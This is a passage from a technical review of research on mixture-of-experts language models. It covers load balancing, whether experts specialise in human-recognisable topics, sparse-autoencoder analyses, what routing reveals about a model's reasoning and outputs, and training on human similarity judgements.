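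Perpendicular rows don't guarantee an even load. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) send both example tokens to expert 1. Wang and colleagues add that all the rows could be perpendicular to the directions in which the data vary most, and the router would then miss most of the differences between tokens. In practice, Omi and colleagues found that every expert stayed in use, which is a weaker requirement than equal loads. Their larger model reached a perplexity of 8.304, against 8.517 with the standard loss, and needed 36% fewer tokens to match the standard model's final loss. Different experts also produced less similar outputs for the same token. But in their smaller model, loss-free balancing did nearly as well as perpendicular rows, with a perplexity of 13.71 against 13.69, while the standard loss gave 14.09. Much of the gain may therefore come from dropping the standard loss rather than from preserving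 similarity.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*, keep a loss but aim for balance over the whole data distribution. They choose a convex function φ that is lowest when the experts' average probabilities are equal. Computing φ separately for each batch gives a biased answer. With φ equal to half the sum of squares, for example, two batches with average probabilities (1, 0) and (0, 1) each score ½, but their combined average, (½, ½), scores ¼. The method therefore keeps a running average m of the probabilities over many batches and uses it in place of fᵢ:

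m ← (1 − η) m + η (P₁, …, P_N)

L_φ = Σᵢ (∂φ/∂mᵢ) Pᵢ

where η controls how quickly the average forgets old batches. This has much the same purpose as sharing counts between processors, but it uses memory instead of communication. The gradient still flows through Pᵢ to every row, so the method doesn't restore the separate histories that Ahrac and colleagues consider important. If the average covers enough varied text, however, the balancing pressure should apply mainly to directions shared by the whole corpus and leave the router free to use those that distinguish topics. The method outperformed the standard loss on reasoning and coding benchmarks and kept loads more even.

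Ahrac and colleagues also built a router with no trained weights. Each expert has a centroid, a running average of the hidden states the router has sent to it. The router sends each token to the six experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity with the token's hidden state, after adjusting the similarities with a loss-free bias. The table compares this router with three trained ones in the same one-billion-parameter design. Overload is the fraction by which the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, so 0.526 means 52.6% more tokens than average.

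| Router | Overload | Training perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss and z-loss | 0.526 | 15.09 |
| Loss-free, with a weak loss within each sequence | 0.102 | 15.03 |
| Loss-free | 0.084 | 15.01 |
| Centroids | 0.037 | 15.40 |

The centroid router had the most even load, and its perplexity was only 2.6% higher than that of the loss-free router. So much of what a trained router does resembles grouping nearby hidden states. The extra prediction error fell mainly on rare tokens and on tokens between groups, which a group's average represents poorly. The result comes from one model size and one architecture, and Ahrac and colleagues present the router as a test of their theory, not as a practical design.

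The centroid router's routes also follow the raw geometry of hidden states most closely, including its distortions. If the hidden states share a strong direction, all 64 centroids contain it and have high cosine similarities with one another. This is another reason why similar router rows don't prove that a router has failed.

None of these methods is clearly better overall. In more than 2,000 training runs, Li and colleagues found that most reasonable balancing settings performed about equally well, and that the number and size of experts mattered much more. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026), a model with 10.3 billion parameters averaged 0.643 on seven benchmarks with loss-free balancing and 0.663 with the standard loss.

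### Does better balancing make experts easier to recognise?

Equal loads limit how well experts can match human categories, which need not be equal in size. In a layer with eight experts and k = 1, each expert must take 12.5% of the tokens. If punctuation makes up 20% of the tokens, at least two experts must handle it, and a topic that makes up 2% must share an expert with other content.

Qiu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a different balancing rule can make experts specialise in categories people use, such as code and mathematics. Other changes to training can also help. Teng and colleagues kept the standard balancing loss but gave more weight to errors from poorly performing experts, and domains and experts became more closely linked.

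Both studies categorise texts by domain, so their results could reflect vocabulary rather than subject matter. A micro-batch of mathematics contains many equals signs, and a router that must balance load within it cannot send them all to one expert. Balancing load over the whole batch removes this constraint, so experts for particular symbols could emerge and look like experts in mathematics. Olson and colleagues' test with one word in two senses would help to separate these explanations if someone ran it on two models that differed only in how many sequences they balanced over.

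The geometric evidence bears less directly on human judgements of similarity. Ahrac and colleagues infer from the similarity of router rows that the load-balancing loss erodes specialisation, and Omi and colleagues infer from less similar outputs that their experts are more specialised. Neither measurement involves human categories. Two experts can have perpendicular router rows and very different outputs while each handles a mixture of tokens that no person would group together.

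## Can people say what an expert does?

Studies from 2026 give conflicting answers. Some describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, some describe a few experts as active in every subject, and others find that one expert handles several unrelated things. Part of the conflict comes from differences in method. Some researchers measured how often the router selects an expert, while others measured how much the expert adds to the layer's output. They also divided text differently, some into broad subjects and others into thousands of fine features.

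### More features than dimensions

Vectors with n entries can point in at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to represent many more than n features, such as "this text is in French" or "a bracket needs closing". According to the theory of superposition, which *RouterInterp* starts from, each feature has its own direction, but the directions are not all perpendicular.

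For example, a plane has only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three features along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If the first two features are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

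It also makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The first entry of the vector is non-zero for all three features, so it has no single meaning. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron that responds to a single feature monosemantic.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to separate the features again. It turns a vector x into a much longer list of latents, z, and then rebuilds x from that list:

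z = TopK(W_enc (x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases b and c to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. Ideally, each latent stands for one feature. For OLMoE, *RouterInterp* uses SAEs with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active for each token. The SAEs' reconstructions leave out less than 1% of the variance in the hidden states at layer 3, but 22% at layer 15. To find out what a latent represents, researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate it most and write a short description.

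### Are the neurons inside experts easier to read?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that sparse routing reduces superposition. They compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which send every token through the same feed-forward network. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX subscripts and import statements in code, they trained k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use only the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without the concept. If a probe works with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept.

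They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With k = 1, probes on experts often scored nearly perfectly, while probes on dense models did much worse. The gap narrowed as k grew. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time did better still.

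However, the method of comparison favours the mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, the researchers reported results for the best layer of a dense model but the best single expert from any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. They had 36 layers to choose from in Qwen3-4B and 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which together have about 13 times as many neurons as those layers. The paper describes only one split of the data, 75% for training the probes and 25% for testing them, so the researchers seem to have chosen the best layers and experts using the same test scores they report.

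They also tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, which made lucky scores more likely because the test sets were smaller. Of the 5,000 tokens they began with for each concept, an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 312 and be tested on 78 of them, while a dense layer would be tested on 1,250. If every probe had a true accuracy of 85% and their errors were independent, the best of 36 dense probes would score about 87%, and the best of 6,144 expert probes about 97%.

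The filtering can also upset the researchers' equal balance of positive and negative examples. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" gets an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. The trend with sparser routing has a similar problem, because Mixtral, the least sparse of the six models, has only 256 experts to choose from.

A fairer test would pick the best expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would also divide each dense layer into comparable groups of neurons and test both kinds of model on the same tokens. The neurons in experts may well be less polysemantic, but this experiment can't show by how much. An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, and even if each had one clear meaning, those meanings need not have anything in common.

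### Experts active in every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that a few experts receive much of the routing weight whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. For each question, they recorded the router's softmax weights for all experts at the last token, then averaged these weights within each domain. From the experts that ranked in the top k in at least eight domains, they selected those with the best combinations of high average rank and stability across domains, and called them a layer's standing committee.

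In nine sample layers from OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the committees had two to five members and received between 30% and 70% of the total weight. In layer 11 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, three of the 64 experts received 61% of the weight. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tended to activate committee members in several domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and syntax and that the other experts supply specialist knowledge.

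If routing weight were spread evenly, three of 64 experts would receive about 5% of it. Load balancing should keep the average over ordinary text fairly close to that, so a share of 61% suggests that the last token of an exam question is unusual. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way, for instance with the word "Answer" and a colon. The router would then receive nearly the same token in every domain, and we could learn little about the subject from similar routing. The paper also cites supplementary evidence from general web text, which has no fixed ending, so the prompt format may not be the whole explanation.

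The committee's membership is not very stable either. When the researchers cut the number of experts OLMoE uses per token from eight to six, only 39% of the original members remained, and when they cut it to four, only 17% did.

They also removed the committee from one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the weights of the remaining experts. Accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in three representative layers, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to over a third. Removing any experts with so much of the weight would probably do serious damage, because the rescaling greatly amplifies the others. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare the committee with random or equally busy experts.

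The finding doesn't rule out specialists. A few experts could receive most of the weight in every domain while the others split the remaining work by topic. Averages over nine broad domains would not show which topics each of them handles.

### One theme or many?

There are far more fine-grained topics than experts, so each expert must handle several. *RouterInterp* asks whether the topics that share an expert are related, like anatomy and diseases, or unrelated. It gives two reasons to expect unrelated topics. First, topics that rarely occur together interfere less, as in the example with three features in a plane. Second, balancing the load within small batches pushes texts on one topic towards different experts.

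To test this, the researchers looked for the latents that best explain why the router selects an expert. Let m be the expert's routing margin, the gap between its logit and the score it has to beat to be selected. The effect of latent f on the margin is approximately

z_f (d_f · ∇m)

where z_f is the latent's activation, d_f is its direction (a column of W_dec) and ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state. For each expert, the researchers chose the 20 latents whose positive effect was most specific to tokens that the router sent there. A language model described each latent, a text-embedding model turned the descriptions into vectors, and k-means sorted these vectors into about 50 clusters.

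An expert's 20 latents fell into 11.3 clusters on average in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, and into 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. Latents with a single coherent theme would be expected to form one cluster, and a random selection about 16.6. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responded to words for bruises and other injuries, punctuation in code, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

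Experts are therefore more coherent than a random mixture but far from having one theme each. Both reference points are questionable. A coherent domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so expecting one cluster per expert is too strict. The random figure holds only if the clusters are equal in size. If five of them held half of all the latents, a random selection of 20 latents would fall into only about 13.4 clusters, and the experts would look less coherent by comparison.

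The researchers assigned each latent to at most one expert, which may also have made experts look more mixed than they are. If two experts both handle medical text, each gets only some of the medical latents, and the rest of its list consists of other latents.

### Which expert produces each feature?

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, describe experts as much more specialised. They trained SAEs on the *output* of three mixture-of-experts layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million latents each. This output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce, and a latent's value before the TopK step is a dot product with that sum plus a constant. If v is the latent's row of the encoder and b is its bias, the value is

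v · Σⱼ wⱼ Eⱼ(h) + b = Σⱼ wⱼ (v · Eⱼ(h)) + b

The right-hand side has one term for each selected expert, so it gives each expert's contribution to the latent exactly. The expert with the largest weight may not contribute the most. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their outputs have dot products of 1 and 5 with v. They contribute 0.6 and 2, so the expert with the smaller weight provides 77% of the total.

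The researchers discarded negative contributions, converted the rest to shares and averaged these over 1.5 billion tokens. They called an expert dominant for a latent if its average share was at least 20%. In the three layers, between 57% and 62% of latents had exactly one dominant expert, and most of the others had two. "Dominant" is a strong word for a 20% share, but that is far above the 0.8% each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally.

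Most pairs of experts dominated almost entirely different latents, and between 37.5% and 40.5% of pairs had none in common. Low average overlap is expected when 128 experts divide a million latents and most latents have only one or two dominant experts. The distribution of the overlap is more informative. At layer 30, a tenth of the pairs accounted for 78.5% of the overlap, and in 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, both experts belonged to the same broad domain, such as computing.

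To find out what the experts do, Zhuo and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 of each expert's latents at layer 30. They then chose four experts with clear themes and asked GPT-5.5 which descriptions fitted each theme. The last column gives the share of descriptions that fitted among latents from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its latents | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
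| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

Some experts don't fit a single theme. Expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health, much like the mixtures in *RouterInterp*. Counting tokens would have missed the algorithm theme. For example, one of this expert's latents is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search, and the sign alone doesn't show that it comes from one.

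GPT-5.5 also named all 128 experts and sorted them into 11 domains. It assigned 28 experts to computing and 20 to mathematics and reasoning, while art appeared in only one expert's label. Another 36 experts went to domains that are not subjects, such as punctuation and document structure, so a study that sorts text only by subject would miss them.

The shares in the table count every latent equally, however often it is active, so they don't show that 86.7% of the Java expert's activity is on Java. SAEs also sometimes split one feature into several latents, which could inflate a topic's share. The four themes are the clearest examples from one layer of one model, so they are a poor guide to the average expert.

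### Do these accounts conflict?

*RouterInterp* ranks latents by how well they explain when an expert is selected, while Zhuo and colleagues look at what the expert contributes once selected. Both could be right about the same expert. For example, the router might send an expert Java code and recipes, but the expert might contribute strongly only to latents about Java. The models also differ in how many experts they have per layer: Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128, OLMoE has 64 and gpt-oss-20b has 32. When a layer has more experts, each has fewer topics to cover.

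The conflict is real if the claim is that a typical expert has one theme. *RouterInterp* rejects this claim, while Zhuo and colleagues make the weaker claim that most experts concentrate on "a few themes". Measuring the remaining disagreement would require counting the clusters for both kinds of latent in the same model, with the same SAE descriptions and clustering, which neither study did.

The standing committee is compatible with both accounts because it concerns routing weight averaged over broad domains. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a few experts can receive most of the weight at the end of exam questions even though every expert dominates some latents over a large corpus. The 60% overlap in experts between different authors' solutions to the same mathematics problem also cannot show how specialised experts are, because it is measured over whole texts, not features.

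### Overlapping inputs, separate features

In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) report that experts overlap heavily, which seems to contradict the nearly separate sets of latents. They studied six models, including the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each expert, they fitted a 128-dimensional subspace to the hidden states that the router sends to it. They measured the distance between two experts' subspaces, from 0 (identical) to 1 (perpendicular). They then divided the average distance by a similar one within experts, measured between an expert's whole subspace and subspaces fitted to small neighbourhoods of its own tokens.

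This ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.06 over 18 layers, so the subspaces of different experts were about as far apart as an expert's subspace and its own local parts. But experts were not interchangeable, because the subspaces of the experts that the router chose captured more of a token's hidden state than those of alternative experts with similar loads. The uncaptured part was typically 1.28 times as large for the alternatives.

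Tian and colleagues then tested whether the chosen experts cover different parts of the hidden state. In DeepSeek-MoE, the next expert on the router's list explained 2.6 percentage points more of what the earlier experts left unexplained than the strongest unselected expert did. When they replaced the earlier experts with alternatives, this advantage grew to about 8.4 points. The experts chosen for a token therefore tend to cover the same directions, a pattern the researchers call coherent overlap. Adding the extra experts still improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, and the other 15 were inconclusive.

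This finding concerns the experts' inputs, while Zhuo and colleagues studied features of their outputs. Two experts can receive similar hidden states and process them differently. Superposition also allows separate sets of features to occupy the same space. In a plane, one expert could dominate features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another could dominate features along (1, 1) and (1, −1). The two experts would share no features, yet each pair of directions spans the whole plane. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average expert at layer 30 dominates about 9,200 latents, several times the number of dimensions in the hidden state.

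Overlapping subspaces are also weak evidence about the router's decisions. The directions in which hidden states vary most are often not the ones that determine routing, as Labzin and colleagues found in OLMoE.

### How well do descriptions predict routing?

A description of an expert is useful only if it lets someone predict which tokens the expert will process. Herbst and colleagues report that a one-sentence description usually does this. For each expert, they found the passages in which its weighted output was largest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 of them, along with the words that the output promoted, and wrote a label such as "Closing LaTeX environments". The same model then used the label to separate 10 more passages of this kind from 10 in which other experts were active. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most labels.

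*RouterInterp* tests the same labelling method on ordinary selections, using 15 passages in which the router selected the expert and 85 in which it did not. It also has a language model write longer descriptions based on 45 latents per expert. The table gives the average F1 for each method.

| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| The expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
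| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Descriptions based on SAE latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The two sets of scores for the one-sentence labels are not directly comparable. With equal numbers of positive and negative passages, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67, and the scorer in *RouterInterp* also had stricter instructions. The choice of passages probably affects the scores too. Herbst and colleagues processed two million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would receive about 250,000, but they kept only the 40 strongest passages for each expert, so a label can fit those passages without describing most of the other tokens the expert processes.

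Herbst and colleagues also tested labels on new sentences. For 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini wrote sentences that should activate the expert and make it promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to that word. Only eight experts process each token, so this mainly shows that the router selected the expert, which would happen by chance about one time in eight. The labels therefore predict routing, at least for examples written to fit them.

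Their evidence that experts perform fine-grained tasks rather than cover broad domains is weaker. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In the late layers, the difference was greatest with 5,000 clusters. But splitting a cluster cannot reduce this difference, so finer clusters would tend to increase it even for an expert in a broad domain.

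The SAE latents carry a good deal of information about routing. When *RouterInterp* trains classifiers on all the active latents, they predict the selected experts with an F1 of 0.73 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.30 for token counts. In other layers the score ranges from 0.44 to 0.79. With only the strongest latent for each token, the layer 12 score falls to 0.19, so routing depends on many features at once, which makes it hard to describe in words. The written descriptions reach an F1 of only 0.49, and in one version of the test, more than half of the scorer's "yes" answers were wrong.

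### Did anyone ask human readers?

Language models wrote and scored nearly all of these descriptions. *RouterInterp* is the only one of the five studies that reports ratings by human readers. Two people read each of 150 passages alongside a description of an expert and judged whether the passage matched. They agreed with each other 81% of the time (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49) and with the language model 86% of the time (κ = 0.60). The model therefore seems a reasonable substitute for a human scorer, though the test covered only 25 experts in one layer. The paper does not report how often the raters predicted the routing correctly.

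The claim that experts combine unrelated features depends on clusters that no human readers checked. It relies on distances between text embeddings of short descriptions, and these distances can differ from human judgements of similarity. Independent readers also did not check GPT-5.5's decisions about which latents concern Java or geometry, although these decisions are probably easier to get right.

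The odd-one-out task would test the grouping directly. Readers would see descriptions of three latents, two from the same expert and one from another. If experts grouped features at random, readers would pick out the latent from the other expert a third of the time. A higher score would show how far the experts' groupings match people's.

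## How much of a model's behaviour can be read from its routing?

Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder that recovered more than 90% of the tokens in short passages using only the record of which experts processed each token. They recommend treating routing records as no less sensitive than the text itself.

But a trained decoder can use patterns that no person could interpret, and it recovers only text that the model has already processed. It's harder to tell from the routes what the model is doing with the text or what it will write next.

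### From the prompt to the answer

A language model processes the prompt in the prompt phase, then writes its answer token by token in the generation phase. Wang and colleagues compared the two phases in Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model trained to follow instructions. They used three kinds of prompt pairs. The first asked for explanations of different concepts in the same style, the second for explanations of the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and the third for solutions to competition problems in different languages. For each pair, they measured how often each expert processed a token and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of frequencies.

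In the prompt phase, all the pairs of prompts activated nearly the same experts. During generation, routing stayed similar for some pairs but diverged sharply for others as the answers grew longer. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that studies of expert use have to cover the whole answer.

However, the test provides little evidence about what a closer look at the prompt phase could reveal. If two 30-token prompts differ only in the word that names the language, that word accounts for about 3% of the expert selections, so the overall frequencies will barely change even if the word is routed to completely different experts. A person who read the two prompts would expect different answers, and the routing at that word, or at the last token of the prompt, might also indicate that the answers will differ.

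### When unrelated prompts use the same experts

Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, and a Wikipedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. In its later layers, the model used nearly identical sets of experts for the two texts throughout the prompt phase. The sets diverged once the model began to answer the exam question.

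To see how common this was, the researchers counted how often the model used each expert on a single paragraph they had written. They then pruned each of the last few layers to its 12 most-used experts out of 32. With one or two layers pruned, the prediction loss on prompts about four different topics rose by less than 10%. It rose much more when the texts included completions, whether written by gpt-oss-20b or another model, so the removed experts mattered more for the answers than for the prompts.

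The percentages probably exaggerate the contrast, because a model usually predicts its own answers better than a user's text. If the loss is 3 on a prompt and 0.5 on an answer, an increase of 0.3 is 10% of the prompt loss but 60% of the answer loss. The expert frequencies are better evidence of a change between phases because they don't depend on the size of the loss.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the overlap comes from the fixed way gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. It first writes a marker that opens its reasoning, and in both of their sample outputs the next words are "We need to". The last layers prepare the next token, so if every answer starts the same way, the hidden states in those layers may converge whatever the prompt is about. Removing the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is, reduced the overlap. ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, which follows instructions but does not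 write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable overlap.

This hypothesis best explains the routing of the prompt's last token, which produces the first token of the answer. But the overlap covers whole prompts, including the 2,500-token Wimbledon passage. Perhaps the late layers prepare for the answer's opening at every position, since developers usually train chat models to predict answers rather than the user's next word. The effect may also be specific to gpt-oss-20b. In a dense reasoning model from another developer, hidden states grew more similar with depth, but the prompt and the answer did not separate clearly in the late layers.

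Wang and colleagues also produced overlap artificially by repeating each input up to 12 times. In models that otherwise used different experts for unrelated texts, the similarity of expert use between domains rose towards the level within a single domain. They attribute this to a stronger shared direction in the hidden states. Repetition also changes the model's task, because after the first copy the model can predict almost every token by copying, whatever the topic.

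The outputs did not converge. In the examples, each of the two repeated inputs led to a continuation on its own subject, one about AI companies and the other about the mathematics of image generation. With four or more copies, each input produced the same continuation every time, even with random sampling. Two texts can therefore have very similar expert frequencies and still lead to outputs on different subjects.

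### Routing as a warning signal

Routing may be more useful for detecting unusual input. Wang and colleagues found that router confidence was lower on average for scrambled text. But scrambled text is an extreme case, and a difference in averages doesn't show how often a detector would miss unusual text or raise a false alarm.

Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, measured how well a vision-language model's routing predicts whether an object named in a question is missing from the picture. If someone asks "What color is the dog?" about a picture without a dog, the model may name a colour anyway. The researchers recorded the router's probabilities for every expert in every layer at the word "dog", before the model answered. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers of 128 experts, this gives 6,144 numbers. They trained a linear classifier to predict from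 these numbers whether the object was missing, using 20,000 pairs of images, each with an original photograph and an edited version without the object.

The classifier's AUC is the chance that it scores a random image without the object higher than a random image with it. Guessing gives 0.5. On new images from the same dataset, GQA-Inpaint, the AUC was 0.9988 for Qwen and 0.9956 for a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. On a different dataset, OBER, it fell to 0.81 for Qwen and 0.78 for Gemma.

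When the score passed a threshold, the model received an instruction to check whether the object was there before answering again. The table shows the effect on smaller sets of images that a researcher had checked by hand.

| Model | Dataset | Images reviewed | Accuracy without review | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | GQA-Inpaint | 50.4% | 66.75% | 89.00% |
| Qwen | OBER | 83.9% | 83.39% | 95.57% |
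| Gemma | GQA-Inpaint | 50.8% | 80.00% | 93.42% |
| Gemma | OBER | 52.2% | 93.91% | 95.30% |

Most of Qwen's gain comes from the instruction rather than the routing. Reviewing every image gave accuracies of 86.25% on GQA-Inpaint and 95.30% on OBER. The detector added 2.75 points on GQA-Inpaint and almost nothing on OBER, but it reduced the number of reviews by half on GQA-Inpaint and by 16% on OBER.

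A threshold chosen on one dataset also worked poorly on the other. Half of the OBER images lacked the object, but Qwen's detector also flagged 79 of the 115 that contained it. Reviewing these images turned 27 of 395 correct answers into wrong ones. Choosing a new threshold using some of the OBER images raised the detector's average accuracy from 65% to 78%.

A classifier trained on the hidden states of a single layer did as well as the routing-based detector, with an AUC of 0.9987 in the best layers. The routing-based detector also used the probabilities of experts that the layer did not select, which are unavailable to someone who sees only the selected experts. Every image without the object had been edited, so the classifier may have responded partly to traces of editing. Testing with unedited photographs that never contained the object would check this.

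Without review, Qwen answered correctly for only 37% of the GQA-Inpaint images that lacked the object, although its routing distinguished nearly all of them. The routing showed that the object was missing, but not whether the model's answer would reflect that.

### Following a model as it reasons

Routing during generation can show what kind of step a model is taking. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) split Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions to mathematical problems into 78,955 short segments, and GPT-5.5 labelled each one as planning, execution, restatement, fact, reflection or conclusion. A linear classifier predicted the label from the router logits at one token in one layer with an average F1 of 0.61 over the six labels, compared with 0.10 for always choosing the most common label. With logits from nine layers, the score was 0.66, the same as for hidden states.

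A segment's wording also predicts much of this. Classifiers for whole segments scored 0.71 with router logits, 0.62 with the tokens' starting vectors and 0.57 with word frequencies. The router logits therefore contain some information that the wording doesn't, but probably less than the comparison with guessing suggests. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and the study reports no check against human labels.

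Someone who sees only which experts a model selects can still learn a good deal about its reasoning. A classifier that identified kinds of reasoning using only how often four layers selected each expert scored 0.70 on new solutions from the same dataset. It scored 0.56 when trained on one domain, such as code or science, and tested on another. So the link between experts and kinds of reasoning extends beyond one subject, although a classifier has to learn it from labelled examples.

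### Three kinds of opacity

People who call routing opaque may mean that they cannot explain why the router chose an expert, do not know what the expert contributes, or cannot predict what the model will write. Progress on one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others.

**Why the router chose an expert.** Descriptions based on SAE latents, as in *RouterInterp*, try to answer this in terms of meaning. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, instead record where in the network part of the decision came from. They give the router a second vector, s, which the experts never see. The router logits become

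g = P h + Q s

where Q is a second router matrix. The vector s starts at zero, and each layer adds a learned update to it. At layer L it is therefore the sum of the earlier updates Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. If qₐ and q_b are the rows of Q for experts a and b, the advantage that s gives to a over b is

(qₐ − q_b) · s = Σₗ (qₐ − q_b) · Δₗ, with the sum over the layers l before L

Javat and Kazakov call the list of separate terms a routing ledger. For example, if three earlier layers contribute 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, s favours expert a over expert b by 0.8, and most of that comes from the first of the three. The sum is exact, but it leaves out P h, the contribution of the ordinary hidden state. If P h favours b by 1, b still gets the higher score.

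The researchers built the design into two models of about 1.4 billion parameters, where it added less than 1% to the computation. The routers relied heavily on s. Removing its contribution at a single layer changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in one model and 69.9% in the other.

Even so, a large entry in the ledger does not always mean a large effect. When the researchers deleted individual updates and let the model recompute everything that followed, the correlation between an update's entry and its effect was 0.37 in one model and 0.82 in the other. Scores based on gradients correlated more strongly with the effect, at 0.77 and 0.89. The ledger also doesn't show why a layer made a particular update. Javat and Kazakov do not claim that the entries of s have a human meaning or that the design makes a model safer.

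A complete record of a model's routing would not show what each expert contributes. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that different domains rely on different neurons within the same expert, to a greater extent than routing can explain. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) reports that replacing an expert changes the routing in later layers, and that accounting for this can change which combinations of experts seem important.

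Knowing when an expert is active can also mislead us about what blocking it would do. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng blocked the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B most associated with each kind of reasoning. Blocking reflection experts made solutions 5% longer, although one might expect less double-checking to shorten them. Blocking 200 planning experts made solutions 22% shorter. The models in the study usually reached a first answer early and then planned one check after another, and blocking the planning experts made them more likely to stop.

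Blocking the planning experts had a fairly general effect. Across four models and four benchmarks, it reduced the number of tokens by a median of 30.4%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Blocking random sets of the same number of experts made the answers longer in 14 of the 16 cases. The researchers found this by intervening, because the routing alone had not shown which experts to block.

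Routing has been least informative about what the model will write. *Beyond the Trace* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarised a model's hidden states as 64 readings with names such as "caution" and "arithmetic". It reconstructed these readings from expert use during an attempt at a problem, with a median correlation between 0.69 and 0.86 depending on the model and its settings.

Using the reconstructed readings to pick one of gpt-oss-20b's 64 attempts at each competition problem gave the right answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for picking at random and 71.7% for taking the most common answer. In gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using the routing to stop unpromising attempts and start again raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 points over a control that swapped the scores between attempts at the same problem.

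Chen, Zhao and colleagues caution that their readings do not predict the outcome before the model has committed to an answer. The study counted attempts that never finished as failures, so the gain from stopping early may come partly from attempts that were stuck.

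## Can training bring the geometry closer to human judgement?

Developers can try to bring a model's geometry closer to human judgement by training it on human similarity judgements. The main evidence about this approach so far comes from image models. Attempts to make routers easier to interpret mostly train the model to separate topics or experts more clearly, which doesn't necessarily bring its geometry closer to human judgement.

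### Teaching image models with human choices

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started from people's odd-one-out choices about the THINGS objects. Those choices cover only one photograph of each object, and collecting more is expensive, so the researchers used them to adjust one large model, the teacher. They then had the teacher label a much larger set of images.

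The teacher was a version of SigLIP that gives each image a vector x with 1,152 entries. The researchers learned an adjustment to these vectors:

x′ = W x + b

Dot products between the adjusted vectors then predict how likely people are to choose each pair in a triplet, using the same formula as Hebart's group. A recorded choice shows which answer someone gave but not how close the decision was, so the researchers used a statistical model of the THINGS data to estimate how people's answers would divide among the three options. They fitted W and b to these estimates. This raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, with a noise ceiling of 66.7%.

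The fit also included a penalty on W:

λ ‖W − w̄ I‖²

where w̄ is the average of the entries on W's diagonal, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero when W stretches every direction equally, which leaves the arrangement of the images as it was.

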